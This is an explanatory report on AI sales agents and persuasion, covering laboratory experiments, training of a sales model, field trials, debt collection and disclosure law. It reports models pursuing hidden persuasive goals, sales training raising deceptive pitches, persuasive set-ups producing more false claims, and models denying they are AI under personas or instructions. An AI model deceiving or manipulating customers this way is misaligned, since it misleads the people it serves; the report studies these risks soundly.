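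Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, cast some doubt on the importance of facts. They tested seven models in two experiments with 19,145 people. Instructing the models to rely on information raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's effect slightly, from 17.4 to 20.3 percentage points, but cut GPT-5's from 20.4 to 11.0. Conversations that cited more sources and numbers changed opinions no more than others, while those that urged people to take concrete action changed them more. These last two results are only correlations, because the models chose their own tactics. The models also changed opinions on immigration more than a human campaign video did, by 20.3 points compared with 13.5, but the comparison is uneven because the video lasted under a minute and the conversations ran for seven turns.

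Manipulative tactics do not explain much either, so far as researchers have measured them. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) gave Google's Gemini 3 Pro a hidden goal in conversations about public policy, finance or health. The nine studies involved 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. The researchers instructed some versions of the model to use specific manipulative tactics, and gave others only the goal and an instruction not to deceive. How often the model used manipulative tactics did not consistently predict how much people changed their beliefs or behaviour. A reviewer who counts such tactics in a sales agent's transcripts may therefore find misconduct, but will learn little about how strongly the agent influences customers.

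### What a trader can change

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) examines what makes one AI more persuasive than another. In the study, 76,977 people in the UK each chatted with one of 19 models, which argued for a position on one of 707 political issues. Typical conversations moved opinions by 8 to 10 points. The table gives the average gain in persuasiveness from each change to the AI.

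| Change | Gain (points) |
|---|---|
| Ten times more computing power in training | 1.6 |
| Newer version of GPT-4o instead of an older one | 3.5 |
| Choosing replies with a persuasion score, open models | 2.3 |
| Choosing replies with a persuasion score, commercial models | 0.6 |
| Instruction to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Personal data about the participant | 0.4 |

The two versions of GPT-4o were about the same size but differed in their post-training, the further training in which a developer shapes how the finished model behaves. The biggest gain in the table thus came from choices OpenAI made for its own reasons, and a trader who rents a model may get a more persuasive agent after an update without asking for one.

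The researchers produced the persuasion score by training a second model on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much each possible reply would change the participant's mind. At every turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest score. This method made a small open model that can run on a laptop at least as persuasive as the older GPT-4o. Training models only to imitate 9,000 successful conversations did not make them significantly more persuasive.

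A trader could easily copy the scoring method, because a shop's chat logs already show which conversations ended in a purchase. Rules that apply only to the developers of the largest models would not cover that trader's agent. The simplest change, an instruction to use facts, needs no training and made the models 27% more persuasive than they were with a basic instruction to be as persuasive as possible.

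### More persuasive and less accurate

The same researchers checked 466,769 factual claims from these conversations, using a model with web search whose ratings closely matched those of professional fact-checkers. About 81% of the claims were accurate, but the most persuasive set-ups were less accurate. When the newer GPT-4o was instructed to use facts and evidence, the share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%. The newer version was also 12.5 points less accurate than the older one. The researchers estimated that an AI with every persuasive feature combined would move opinions by 15.9 points and that 30% of its claims would be inaccurate, compared with 16% in the average set-up.

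The evidence suggests that lying does not make a model more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it became no more persuasive. That test was weak, since the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. But conversations with more false claims were also no more persuasive once the researchers controlled for the total number of claims. The false claims probably appear because a model pushed to produce many facts runs out of accurate ones.

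If so, a trader could insist on accuracy without losing many sales. But customers will not force the trader to insist on it. In the experiments with debaters, Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no relationship between how many of a persuader's claims were false and whether participants thought the persuader had made things up (a correlation of 0.05). False claims were about as persuasive as true ones. The trader's choice of model matters, because accuracy varied widely between the newer models. Some were more accurate than the human persuaders, and others were much less accurate.

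An output filter that checks claims against the shop's catalogue would catch only some of these errors. It would miss a false claim that most laptops need a repair in their third year, for example, because nothing in the catalogue contradicts it.

### The dispute over personal data

Much of the worry about AI persuasion concerns personal data. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* gave early evidence for this worry by showing that messages ChatGPT had matched to people's psychological traits, including messages promoting consumer products, influenced their attitudes and what they said they would do.

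The best-known evidence comes from *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), a trial with 900 people. Each participant debated a social or political question for about ten minutes with GPT-4 or another person. Half of the opponents were told the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. GPT-4 with this information had 81.2% higher odds of moving participants towards its side than a human opponent without it. The same information did not measurably help human opponents.

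The 81.2% increase combines two differences, AI instead of a human and personal data instead of none, though many readers took it as the effect of the data alone. Without the data, GPT-4's odds were 21.9% higher than those of the human opponents, which was not a statistically significant difference. Adding the data raised GPT-4's odds by a further 48.7% (1.219 × 1.487 ≈ 1.81). Only this second increase measures the effect of personalisation, and the original article reported it as statistically significant (p = 0.04).

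That was a calculation error. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Author Correction*, put the p-value at 0.07 and the 95% interval from a fall of 2.9% to a rise of 127.6%. They now say the trial alone cannot establish that personal data gave GPT-4 an extra advantage. A month later, *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) still called personalisation "a decisive factor" and attributed the whole 81.2% to it.

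In the 19-model experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues found that using personal data increased persuasion by 0.43 points (interval 0.22 to 0.64), or about 5% more than without the data. They tried three methods, including training models on participants' attitudes and demographic details, and none added more than a point. Since the correction, this result hardly conflicts with that of the debate trial, which was too small to distinguish a large benefit from none. The 19-model experiment was much larger and indicates a small benefit.

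According to *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026), personalised appeals raised more in donations than generic ones in one study but not in another. Appeals personalised for the wrong kind of person did worse than generic ones in both studies.

Adapting to the customer can still matter. These experiments tested the effect of data that the persuader held beforehand, such as age or politics. In the 19-model experiment, the AI without such data could still read everything the participant typed, so the gain of 0.43 points measures what prior data adds to a conversation. The conversation itself adds more. A 200-word message from GPT-4.5 moved opinions 6.9 points, and a chat with the same model moved them 3.6 points further. Some of that difference must come from the greater amount of text, but some probably comes from answering the person's doubts. In the successful cases in *Ψ-Bench* (2026),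 a benchmark of persuasive dialogues, the persuader also responded to what the other party said. In one, the other party mentioned in passing that they were a lab technician, and the persuader built its argument around a scientific way of thinking.

Adapting the message to the person probably matters more in sales than in political argument. Personalisation can only help if different people respond to different messages. People seem to respond to policy arguments in fairly similar ways, but their needs as customers differ much more. For example, accidental damage cover is valuable to someone who cycles with her laptop, unless her home insurance already includes it. In the book experiment, appeals to readers' stated tastes were also associated with more choices of sponsored books.

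A ban on customer profiles in AI selling might be justified on privacy grounds, but it would probably make agents only slightly less persuasive. Agents could still use what customers tell them during the conversation, and they would be useless as advisers if they didn't. It is also becoming harder to separate this information from a profile. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) notes that assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude now store memories about their users, so a need that someone mentions in one conversation is already stored when the next one begins.

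### From opinions to purchases

Most of these experiments measured opinions, but a sale requires someone to act. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) measured both opinions and actions. Chatbots urged British adults to sign real petitions with their own names and email addresses. The conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in the other.

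How much a version changed opinions was only weakly correlated with how many signatures it gained, at 0.05 across 15 versions in the first experiment and 0.18 across eight in the second. With so few versions, the experiments could have missed a moderate relationship. Factual arguments were among the best ways to change opinions but the least effective of eight ways to obtain signatures, adding 16.2 points. Getting people to plan exactly how they would act added 21.2 points, and leading them from small commitments to larger ones added 20.6. A prompt that let the model combine all the techniques added 23.7. Sales trainers have taught versions of these techniques for decades.

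The findings on speed and volume may not apply to shops. Making the AI write short, slow messages removed its advantage over humans in arguments about policy, but the researchers did not test this with donations or petitions. A rule limiting the length and pace of an AI agent's messages might therefore reduce sales pressure a lot or hardly at all.

The conversations about petitions worked mainly on people who already sympathised with the cause but had not yet acted. Visitors to a shop's website are often in a similar position. For example, if a student has already decided that she needs a laptop, the agent only has to get her to order a particular model today.

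The size of the effects is harder to apply to real sales. Participants risked only a quiz bonus, a signature or part of a pound they had just been given. They were also paid to stay in the conversation, whereas a shopper can close the tab. A pleasant manner also doesn't guarantee a sale. In experiments described in *Sensed but Not Told* (2026), a chatbot's emotional language and apparent personality changed people's trust in it but didn't consistently change how much they donated.

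The argument that AI sellers need stricter rules because they persuade better than people is therefore well supported for typed conversations about opinions and small donations, less so for purchases, and least for phone sales. A voice agent speaking at an ordinary pace of about 150 words a minute would need two minutes to deliver one of the AI's typical 294-word messages, and a human caller can talk just as fast. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) reports that an AI also changed people's minds in spoken conversation, but only 24 people took part in that version, and it included no human persuader for comparison.

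## Field trials of AI sales agents on real customers

Companies have already tried AI agents on millions of shoppers and borrowers. These field trials provide less evidence than the laboratory experiments about what customers noticed or believed, but they record real orders, returns and repayments. The largest trial, Tannenbaum's, tested an agent called Javo that the company had trained specifically to sell.

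### Training a model to sell

General-purpose chatbots rarely try to close a sale. Tannenbaum (2026), in *ChatGPT Can't Sell (And That's Probably a Good Thing)*, searched 56 older conversations in which people asked a GPT model for help with buying something. None of the first replies contained a phrase such as "add to cart" or "book a demo". The model had no shop to sell for, so this is unsurprising, but a trader who wants an agent to propose the next step has to instruct or train it to do so.

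Instructions alone may make an agent pushier without improving its advice. In a pilot with five invented purchases, Tannenbaum told a small OpenAI model to act either as a general assistant or as a responsible sales representative. The sales version proposed a next step in all five cases and the assistant did so in two, but each clearly recommended the right product in only three. When one buyer said they might outgrow their office in six months, the sales version recommended a 24-month contract because the monthly price was lower. Five cases prove little, but a trader who counted only sales would have recorded that contract as a success.

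Javo's training went further and had three parts. Tannenbaum started with Qwen3-32B, an Alibaba model that anyone can download and modify, and a collection of 4.6 million commercial conversations. In the first part, supervised fine-tuning, the model was given the start of a conversation and learned to produce the seller's next message. This teaches a model to write like the sellers in the collection, including the mediocre ones.

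The second part, preference optimisation, used 190,000 pairs of seller messages from similar points in different conversations. In each pair, one message came before progress, such as a booking, a sales lead or a stated intention to buy, and the other came before the customer hesitated or left. Training made the model more likely to write messages like the first and less likely to write messages like the second. Suppose two customers of the invented electronics shop object to the $150 warranty. One seller lists what it covers, and the customer leaves. The other works out the monthly cost, and the customer orders. Training on this pair would make the model more likely to give the monthly cost, even if the second customer had already decided to buy or regretted the order a week later.

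In the third part, 34,000 examples trained the model to offer only discounts that the site's policy allowed, make only claims that the catalogue supported, admit to being an AI when asked, and hand over to a person on request. The table shows how versions of the model performed with simulated customers (language models that play customers) and on a separate test of retail tasks that an agent must complete within a store's policy.

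| Version | Sales score (0–10) | Retail tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5.73 | 65% |
| Fine-tuning only | 6.51 | 70% |
| Full training without the examples of limits | 7.13 | 58% |
| Full training | 7.01 | 73% |
| Best general-purpose model | 6.21 | 73% |

Training for sales without the examples of limits raised the model's sales score but made it much worse at the retail tasks. Adding the examples made it better at those tasks than it had been before the training, and lowered the sales score by only 0.12 points, which is within the margin of error. If this holds for other agents, a trader could train an agent to respect limits while losing almost no sales.

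The training data are not fully explained, however. Tannenbaum later counted 725,219 records, dated up to July 2025, in the main table of the company's conversation database, but did not explain how they relate to the 4.6 million conversations, which ran to March 2026.

In *AI-Salesman*, Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2026) trained a telemarketing model to reason towards what a human expert would say, without rewarding it for purchases. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries several answers and training strengthens those that score highly. At each point in a sales dialogue, the model wrote several candidate replies, each with its reasoning. A candidate scored well if its reasoning was coherent and made the expert's actual reply more probable. Similarity to the expert's reply in meaning and length also counted, but for less.

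Sales results still influenced the agent through a library of scripts, which Zhang and colleagues compiled from successful past dialogues. During a conversation, software classifies the customer's latest message and fetches a matching script. A reviewer can at least read such a library in advance, whereas what Javo learned is spread across billions of numbers inside the model. GPT-4 rated the finished agent 6.00 out of 10 for handling objections, up from 4.77 for the untrained model, but only 4.65 for the factual correctness of those replies.

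Rewarding a model for sales may also make it less truthful. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, instructed two small models to write truthful pitches for electronics, let simulated customers choose between the pitches, and trained the models on the winning ones. Depending on the training method, the share of pitches that misdescribed the product rose from 0.91% to as much as 1.43% for one model, and from 2.28% to as much as 2.60% for the other.

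These increases amount to about five and three pitches in a test set of 1,024. The first model lost some accuracy and became hardly any better at selling. The second did get better at selling, and real people preferred its new pitches in 520 of 925 comparisons. The paper's headline figures, a 6.3% gain in sales and a 14% rise in deception, come from two different ways of training the second model. The experiment supports a modest warning about rewarding models for sales, but it tested written pitches rather than conversations.

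### The Javo trial

From May 1 to September 30, 2026, software randomly assigned 14.8 million visitors on 100 websites to see no agent, Javo, or an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5.2. The two agents had the same chat window, greeting, tools and output filter. On 20 of the sites, some visitors could chat with the shop's own staff instead.

Only about 8% of visitors who saw either agent wrote to it. Comparing the two models on just these visitors is still fair, because they sent their first message before the model had written anything, and the two shares were almost identical (8.07% and 8.06%). If visitors had read the model's messages first, a better agent might have attracted different customers, which would have made the comparison risky.

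| Comparison | Measure | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Javo and no agent | Revenue per visitor | +10.0% | +5.1 to +14.9 |
| Javo and GPT-5.2 | Revenue per visitor | +16.9% | +11.2 to +22.6 |
| Javo and GPT-5.2 | Conversion among chat users | +21.6% | +16.9 to +26.3 |
| Javo and human staff | Conversion among chat users | +0.5% | −5.0 to +6.0 |

Of the people who chatted with Javo on the staffed sites, 11.26% bought, booked or became a lead, compared with 11.20% of those who chatted with human staff. Customers rated Javo 4.42 out of 5 and the staff 4.43, and a conversation with Javo cost 1.8% as much as one with staff. Javo asked about the customer's needs before recommending anything in 82% of conversations, compared with 81% for the staff and 61% for GPT-5.2.

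The trial's safety figures also favour Javo.

| Measure | Javo | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Orders returned | 4.0% | 4.1% with no agent |
| Bookings cancelled | 11.9% | 12.2% with no agent |
| Complaints per 1,000 visitors | 0.18 | 0.20 with no agent |
| Agent messages with an unsupported claim | 0.15% | 0.56% with GPT-5.2 |
| Unauthorised offers | 0 | 3 with GPT-5.2 |
| Agent messages with a banned pressure tactic | 0.01% | 0.05% with GPT-5.2 |

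Auditors read 2,000 conversations with each agent, typically containing three or four agent messages each, so the percentages in the last row correspond to roughly one pressure tactic by Javo and three by GPT-5.2. That difference could easily be chance. The row covers only false scarcity, false urgency and invented popularity. The auditors also looked for pressure after a refusal, but Tannenbaum published no figure for it. The difference in unsupported claims, about 12 messages against 34, is less likely to be chance.

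### Do the sales figures add up?

Tannenbaum, whose company sells Javo, does not claim that the study was registered or that it had independent statistical review or external ethics approval. But one appendix lists deviations from a "registered plan".

Some of the inconsistencies are harmless. The design counted Javo as no worse than human staff if its conversion was at most 10% lower, but the results use a stricter margin of 7%. Javo passes either test, because the interval reaches down only to −5.0%. The trial was also supposed to subtract refunds up to October 30, but the paper dates from October, so some late refunds may be missing.

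The revenue figures are a bigger problem. If revenue per visitor with Javo was 10.0% higher than with no agent and 16.9% higher than with GPT-5.2, then revenue with GPT-5.2 was about 6% lower than with no agent (1.100 divided by 1.169 is 0.941). A clumsy chatbot might drive some customers away, and the loss could be smaller given the uncertainty in both figures. But a site owner would want to know whether adding a leading general model reduces revenue, and Tannenbaum does not report that comparison.

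The 16.9% rise in total revenue is also hard to reconcile with the 21.6% rise in conversion among visitors who chatted. Only 8% of visitors chatted, and the two agents could affect revenue differently only through them. If their average order stayed the same size, they would have to account for 78% of all revenue (16.9 divided by 21.6) to produce that rise. The trial's planning assumptions imply that they made about 29% of purchases, which would produce a gain of roughly 6%. Tannenbaum had forecast 1% to 4%. Much larger orders could explain the difference, but the results give no order values.

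Outsiders cannot tell which figure is wrong, so neither is a reliable estimate of what sales training adds. The result of the comparison with human staff is more believable because it is modest and resembles that of an earlier trial by different researchers. But the human and AI chat windows looked different before the first message, so they may have attracted different customers.

### Shoppers who asked a question before buying

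*Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (Fang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) reports on a large international shopping platform that had too few staff to answer questions before a purchase. In September and October 2023, 44,614 shoppers who asked such a question got either an AI chatbot or an automatic message saying that no customer service was available. The chatbot raised sales by 16.3%, or about 27 cents per shopper. The share of shoppers who bought something rose from about 6.0% to 7.3%, but the average order did not grow.

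Being turned away may have annoyed some shoppers and made the chatbot look better than it was, so Fang and colleagues also compared it with human staff. Sales were 3.7% higher with the chatbot, but the difference was not statistically significant, and the data are compatible with anything from about 6% lower to 14% higher. A chatbot that passed unresolved questions to a person sold the most, 11.5% more than human staff alone, though this difference also narrowly missed statistical significance.

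One researcher worked for the platform and two others were its consultants. The platform did not share the conversations, so nobody outside it can check how much the chatbot informed shoppers and how much it talked them into buying. Across the platform's AI tools, newer and less active shoppers responded most, perhaps because they needed more help or were easier to persuade.

In both trials, AI agents performed about as well as ordinary chat staff, even though the models were about three years apart. The AI had a much clearer lead in the laboratory experiments on political opinions. This may be because a shopper's decision depends heavily on the product and its price, which a seller cannot change by arguing well.

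### Would returns and complaints reveal steering?

Fang and colleagues found no rise in returns and slightly better customer ratings with the chatbot. Tannenbaum's figures for returns and complaints were equally reassuring. Such figures can reveal some bad selling. If an agent wrongly tells customers that a sofa will fit through their door, many of them will return it.

Steering is different because the customer may never learn of it, as the book experiment showed. A reader who gets a decent novel has no reason to return it or complain, even if she would have preferred another. Steering is even harder to notice with a laptop warranty, because a student who buys one without needing it will probably never find out.

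Return rates are also too insensitive to detect moderate harm. If an agent steered one buyer in ten towards an unsuitable product, and these buyers returned their purchases twice as often as everyone else, a normal return rate of 4.0% would rise to 4.4%. The Javo trial allowed a rise of 0.5 percentage points, so the agent would pass. Only about 3,000 shoppers bought anything in the trial of the platform's chatbot, so small changes in returns are hard to detect.

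Figures on what customers bought would be more informative. If an agent moves people to more expensive products, the average order value should rise. On the platform it was 4.5% lower with the chatbot, and the data rule out an increase of more than about 3%. This is fairly good evidence against large-scale upselling, though cheap orders from people who would otherwise have bought nothing could hide some upselling. Average order value also cannot show whether the chatbot steered customers between products at the same price.

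As far as the published accounts show, neither trial tested an agent instructed to promote particular products. A trader who gives its agent such instructions therefore cannot rely on the trials' low return rates.

### Debt collection, where people did better

Debt collectors also try to persuade people to pay, but offer nothing new in return. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?*, studied a Chinese lender's calls to borrowers who had missed a payment. The lender left nearly all borrowers who owed 300 yuan (about $42) or less to AI callers, and moved those who owed more to human callers by the sixth day. Borrowers just above and below that line are otherwise very similar, so a jump in repayment at the line measures the effect of the caller. After about a month, the human callers had collected 9 yuan more than the AI callers for every 100 yuan overdue, after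 adjusting for the timing of payments. After a year, they were still 5 yuan ahead.

In a second experiment, the lender randomly assigned larger debts either to human callers throughout or to an AI for five days and then to human callers. By the fifth day, the AI had collected 12 yuan less per 100 than the human callers. The gap narrowed to 0.8 yuan by day 30 but hardly narrowed further over the next 11 months. Borrowers first called by the AI were also 1 to 2 percentage points more likely to miss each later payment.

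Part of the explanation may be that people feel less bound by a promise to a machine. In the first call that borrowers answered, the share who promised to pay was 21 percentage points lower with the AI, and those who did promise were less likely to keep their word. But the AI also handled conversation poorly. The lender had introduced it in 2018, its voice was obviously synthetic, and it sorted whatever borrowers said into seven categories with scripted replies. The result is therefore not evidence of how a current voice agent would perform. Choi and colleagues contrast it with a 2019 experiment in which AI callers matched proficient staff at selling an attractive loan renewal, at least when they didn't disclose at the start of the call that they were AI.

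Language models have since come into use in debt collection. *Following the Flow the Law Requires* (Pornpichitsuwan, Pachtrachai and Kraisingkorn, 2026) describes a Thai voice agent trained to follow the legally required order of a collection call. The agent has to confirm that it is speaking to the debtor before it mentions the debt, and it can only say sentences from an approved list. Such a list leaves the agent little room to improvise threats or steer the debtor, but it would also prevent a shop's agent from answering an unusual question about a laptop.

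Without special training, language models seem to be soft negotiators. In the simulations in *Debt Collection Negotiations with Large Language Models* (2025), they conceded more than humans did. This may change, because developers are already working on it. *Everyone is unique* (2026) describes a model whose training rewards both the money recovered and the debtor's experience of the conversation. How hard the agent pushes depends on how its training weighs these two rewards.

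### How AI sellers can benefit customers

The weakness of the AI debt collectors would help many shoppers. If people feel less obliged to a machine, they should find it easier to turn down a warranty or leave without buying. Customers of Yamada Denki's voice agent similarly said they could ask a question again without feeling stressed, and 92% of the answers to a survey after the conversation were positive, according to PYMNTS, which cites OpenAI's own success story. An AI seller can still steer people who feel no pressure, but it can spare them much of the embarrassment of refusing a person.

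The best-supported benefit of AI sales agents is that they help customers who would otherwise get no help. On the international platform, no human assistant was available for most of the shoppers' questions. Small traders often have nobody to answer customers either, especially those who write at night or in another language. An agent is also cheap enough to answer a question about a $10 cable, which would rarely be worth a staff member's time. A rule that made AI agents much more expensive to run would take some of this help away, and inexperienced shoppers might lose the most.

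AI sellers may also make fewer false claims than human staff, although the field evidence for this is weaker. Javo made about a quarter as many unsupported claims per message as GPT-5.2, but both are AI agents. The auditors also read 1,000 conversations with human staff, but Tannenbaum did not publish what they found. AI agents are easy to edit, which does help reduce false claims, because a trader who discovers a mistake about the returns policy can correct it for every later customer at once.

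## Telling customers that the seller is a machine

Customers can only feel freer to refuse a machine if they know they are talking to one. The older duties on human sellers don't guarantee this, because they cover who is selling and why, not whether the seller is a machine. Under the US Telemarketing Sales Rule (*Abusive telemarketing acts or practices* in the Code of Federal Regulations), anyone who makes a sales call must promptly and clearly disclose which company is selling, that the call is meant to sell something, and what kind of goods or services are on offer. The FTC, which wrote the rule, explains that Congress insisted on disclosure of the call's purpose. A caller who opens with a friendly survey can keep people on the line who would have hung up on a sales pitch. In the EU, the Consumer Rights Directive imposes a similar duty on traders who phone consumers.

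An AI agent can comply with the existing rule by saying, "I'm calling from your electronics shop to offer you a warranty for your laptop." It doesn't have to add that it is a machine, because only people could hold a sales conversation when regulators wrote the rule. Telling the customer that the seller is a machine, known as identity disclosure, is therefore a new duty. Traders have a reason to resist it, since disclosure eliminated most of the sales in the best-known experiment on the subject.

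### The loan-renewal calls of 2019

In *Machines vs. Humans*, Luo, Tong and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers of a financial services company to six kinds of sales call offering a loan renewal. Proficient staff made one kind, inexperienced staff made another, and a voice chatbot made the other four. The chatbot either never revealed that it was a machine, or revealed it before the conversation, after it, or after the customer had decided whether to buy. The calls were highly structured, which suited the scripted chatbots of the time.

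The undisclosed chatbot sold as much as proficient staff and about four times as much as inexperienced staff. Telling customers before the conversation that the seller was a chatbot cut purchases by more than 79.7%. So for every 100 renewals the undisclosed chatbot sold, the disclosed one would have sold about 20 and an inexperienced employee about 25. Customers who knew they were talking to a machine were curt, ended calls sooner, and thought the chatbot less knowledgeable and empathetic.

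Disclosure reduced sales less when the chatbot identified itself later, and less among customers who had used AI before. *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Sales by Four Times* (2019), a press release from the publisher, INFORMS, attributes the fall of nearly 80% to any disclosure before the purchase, but that figure applies only to disclosure before the conversation.

### Relevant information or prejudice

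Luo and colleagues lean towards the view that customers were prejudiced against a competent seller. If so, a duty to disclose can hurt both customers and sellers. For example, a borrower who would have saved money by renewing her loan might hang up because she dislikes chatbots, and the lender would lose her business. A legislator who accepts this view might allow late disclosure, or require none where the machine is as good as a person.

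Customers may instead have used relevant information. Someone who knows that the caller is a machine may reasonably suspect that it can't understand unusual finances or make an exception. She also knows she can hang up without being rude, so some of the lost sales may have been loans that people would have taken partly out of politeness. On this view, the fall in purchases is an argument for disclosure, because it shows how many sales depended on a false belief about the caller.

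The experiment can't show which explanation is right, since both predict shorter calls and fewer purchases. The chatbot sold as well as proficient staff, but that doesn't show that the loans suited the borrowers. Following the customers who declined would give better evidence. The disclosure probably hurt those who later borrowed elsewhere at a higher price and helped those who managed well without the loan.

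Any prejudice customers have against machines would not justify hiding that the seller is one. If many people wrongly believe that refurbished laptops are unreliable, a shop can show them the failure rates, but it can't sell them refurbished laptops as new. Late disclosure has the same defect, because the customer has already judged the offer under a false impression.

### Does the penalty persist?

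Newer studies suggest the penalty for disclosure is now smaller, although none repeats the 2019 comparison using a current voice agent that sells to consumers. In *Identity Disclosure and Anthropomorphism in Voice Chatbot Design* (2026), Xu, Dai and Yan tested a voice chatbot on 11,000 truck drivers who used a Chinese freight platform. Disclosure reduced the drivers' response rate by about 11%. Giving the chatbot human speech habits, such as interjections and filler words, made drivers more likely to respond and to say they would accept an order, and partly offset the effect of disclosure.

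The 11% fall in responses is not directly comparable with the 79.7% fall in purchases, because the drivers were looking for work and the platform was offering them some. But the result on filler words matters for any disclosure rule, because a trader could say in the first sentence that the seller is a machine and then use "um" and "oh, right" to make the customer forget it.

Tannenbaum's trial is more encouraging for traders, because an AI agent that disclosed what it was matched human staff. Every AI chat window carried the line "I'm an AI shopping assistant". However, the trial had no undisclosed version, so it can't show how the line affected the agent's results. The comparison with staff also covered only visitors who chose to chat. People who dislike chatbots had probably already ignored the window, whereas people who answer a phone call can't screen out an AI agent before the conversation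 starts.

In the fund experiment by Greubel and colleagues, knowing that the adviser was a machine did little to protect people. When promoting the worse fund, the bank's chatbot reduced the share of good choices by 13.6 percentage points more than human advisers did, even though the humans earned a commission for persuading. Participants who worked as financial advisers narrowed the gap but did not close it. These results give legislators little reason to expect that customers will discount what a machine tells them.

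Companies that sell call handling also publish figures, which may be true but suit their business interests. Willing (2025), in *Why AI Disclosure Could Make or Break Customer Trust*, reports that about 4% of callers hang up on human agents and nearly 25% on disclosed AI. The International Franchise Association reports the same figures from Answering Service Care, a call-answering firm that analysed more than a million calls. These figures compare disclosed AI with human agents rather than with undisclosed AI, so they don't separate the effect of disclosure from any dislike of the AI service itself. CallSphere, which sells AI phone agents, reports that callers rate an agent 18% warmer when told at the start that it is AI than when they work it out during the call.

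A new controlled test of disclosure will be hard to run in some places, because it needs a comparison group of customers who aren't told that the seller is a machine. Laws increasingly require that customers be told.

### What the law requires

Since August 2, 2026, Article 50(1) of the EU AI Act has required that people be told when they are interacting directly with an AI system, unless this is obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person. Morgan Lewis' *EU AI Act's Transparency Rules* (2026) explains that the Digital Omnibus amendments postponed only certain duties under Article 50. The main postponement concerns machine-readable marks on generated content and doesn't affect sales chats. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to Mondaq (2026).

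Traders probably cannot avoid disclosure by arguing that everyone recognises a chat widget as a machine. FoxxeLabs' *EU AI Act's Article 50 Transparency Guidelines* reports that the draft guidelines treated coding assistants for professional developers as obvious cases, but customer helpdesk chatbots as probably not obvious. A sales chat is closer to the helpdesk. Customers must also get the information clearly and at the first interaction at the latest, according to Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act update*. This rules out the late disclosure that reduced the penalty in the loan experiment.

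The provider of an AI system must design it to tell people that they are dealing with a machine, as the European Commission's *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers* (2026) describes. A shop that builds an agent and runs it under its own name is probably a provider. A shop that rents a finished agent is usually only a deployer, the Act's term for a business that uses a system. If a deployer edits the greeting so that the agent passes for a person, the vendor's duty as provider under Article 50(1) may not suit the case, and a regulator might do better to treat the shop's conduct as an ordinary misleading practice.

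In the United States, several separate rules apply to AI sales calls. The Telemarketing Sales Rule requires a customer's written agreement before a seller can phone her with a prerecorded message, but it isn't clear that this covers an agent that composes its sentences during the call. The Federal Communications Commission dealt with much of this problem in February 2024, when it ruled that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act. Outbound AI calls therefore need prior consent, as Aissist, a vendor of customer-service agents, also notes. But consent is a poor substitute for disclosure, because a customer who ticked a box months ago may still mistake a lifelike voice for a person.

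The telemarketing rule also bars sellers from "abandoning" more than 3% of answered calls, which means failing to connect the person to a sales representative within two seconds of her greeting. This stops a call centre from dialling many more people than its staff can talk to. If an AI agent counts as a sales representative, one is always free, so the rule no longer limits the number of calls.

Since 2019, California has prohibited using a bot online to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to sell them something. That law requires an intention to mislead, so a prosecutor has to prove more than a customer's confusion. Under the state's new law on customer service chatbots, according to the text in GovBuddy's *AB 1609* (2026), a business with more than $500 million in annual revenue may not represent such a chatbot as human, whatever its intentions. If a reasonable person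 would probably take the chatbot for a human, the business must also clearly disclose that it is a machine, and do so in the medium of the conversation, which means aloud on a phone call. The governor signed the law on September 28, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027.

Aissist lists Maine and Utah as other states that prohibit chatbots from posing as people where customers could be misled. No single federal law covered AI disclosure in customer service when the International Franchise Association reviewed the subject, although the Keep Call Centers in America Act of 2025 proposed one.

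### Agents that deny being machines

A label in the chat window is little use on the phone, and customers who doubt the label will ask whether the seller is an AI or a human. In *Disclosure by Design* (2026), Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute tested how six models, all from 2025 or earlier, answer that question. They asked each model in 20 ways, under 35 system prompts, and repeated every combination ten times.

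Most of the models disclosed that they were AI almost every time when given a plain prompt such as "You are a helpful assistant". A simple persona, such as a 20-year-old woman called Jane, cut the rate to below 50% for most of them in text answers. When the prompt prohibited disclosure, no model disclosed that it was AI in more than 1.5% of its text answers. The rate stayed below 25% when the prompt contained both the prohibition and the instruction "Always disclose you are AI when asked".

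The researchers counted evasive answers as failures, so a rate below 50% does not mean that the models claimed to be human more than half the time. They also asked only one question per conversation, and only in English. Even so, the result for personas should worry honest traders, because many would give an agent a name and a cheerful character, and such an agent may deny being a machine without being told to.

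Gausen and colleagues want developers to train disclosure into the model so that a deployer can't remove it with an instruction. Until that works, a trader could use an output filter that detects when a customer asks whether the seller is a machine and supplies a fixed, truthful answer. The question takes few forms, so this should be much easier than filtering out subtle steering.

### The right to reach a person

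Some customers who learn that they are talking to a machine will want a human. Wilson (2026) reported in July 2026, in *EU gives consumers right to talk to human instead of AI chatbot*, that shoppers would soon have the right to one under EU rules that Ireland's Department of Finance was implementing. These are almost certainly the rules in *Directive 2023/2673* (European Union, 2023), which has applied since June 19, 2026. If so, the right covers only financial services sold at a distance, such as loans and insurance, rather than shopping in general, though some of the directive's other rules apply more widely.

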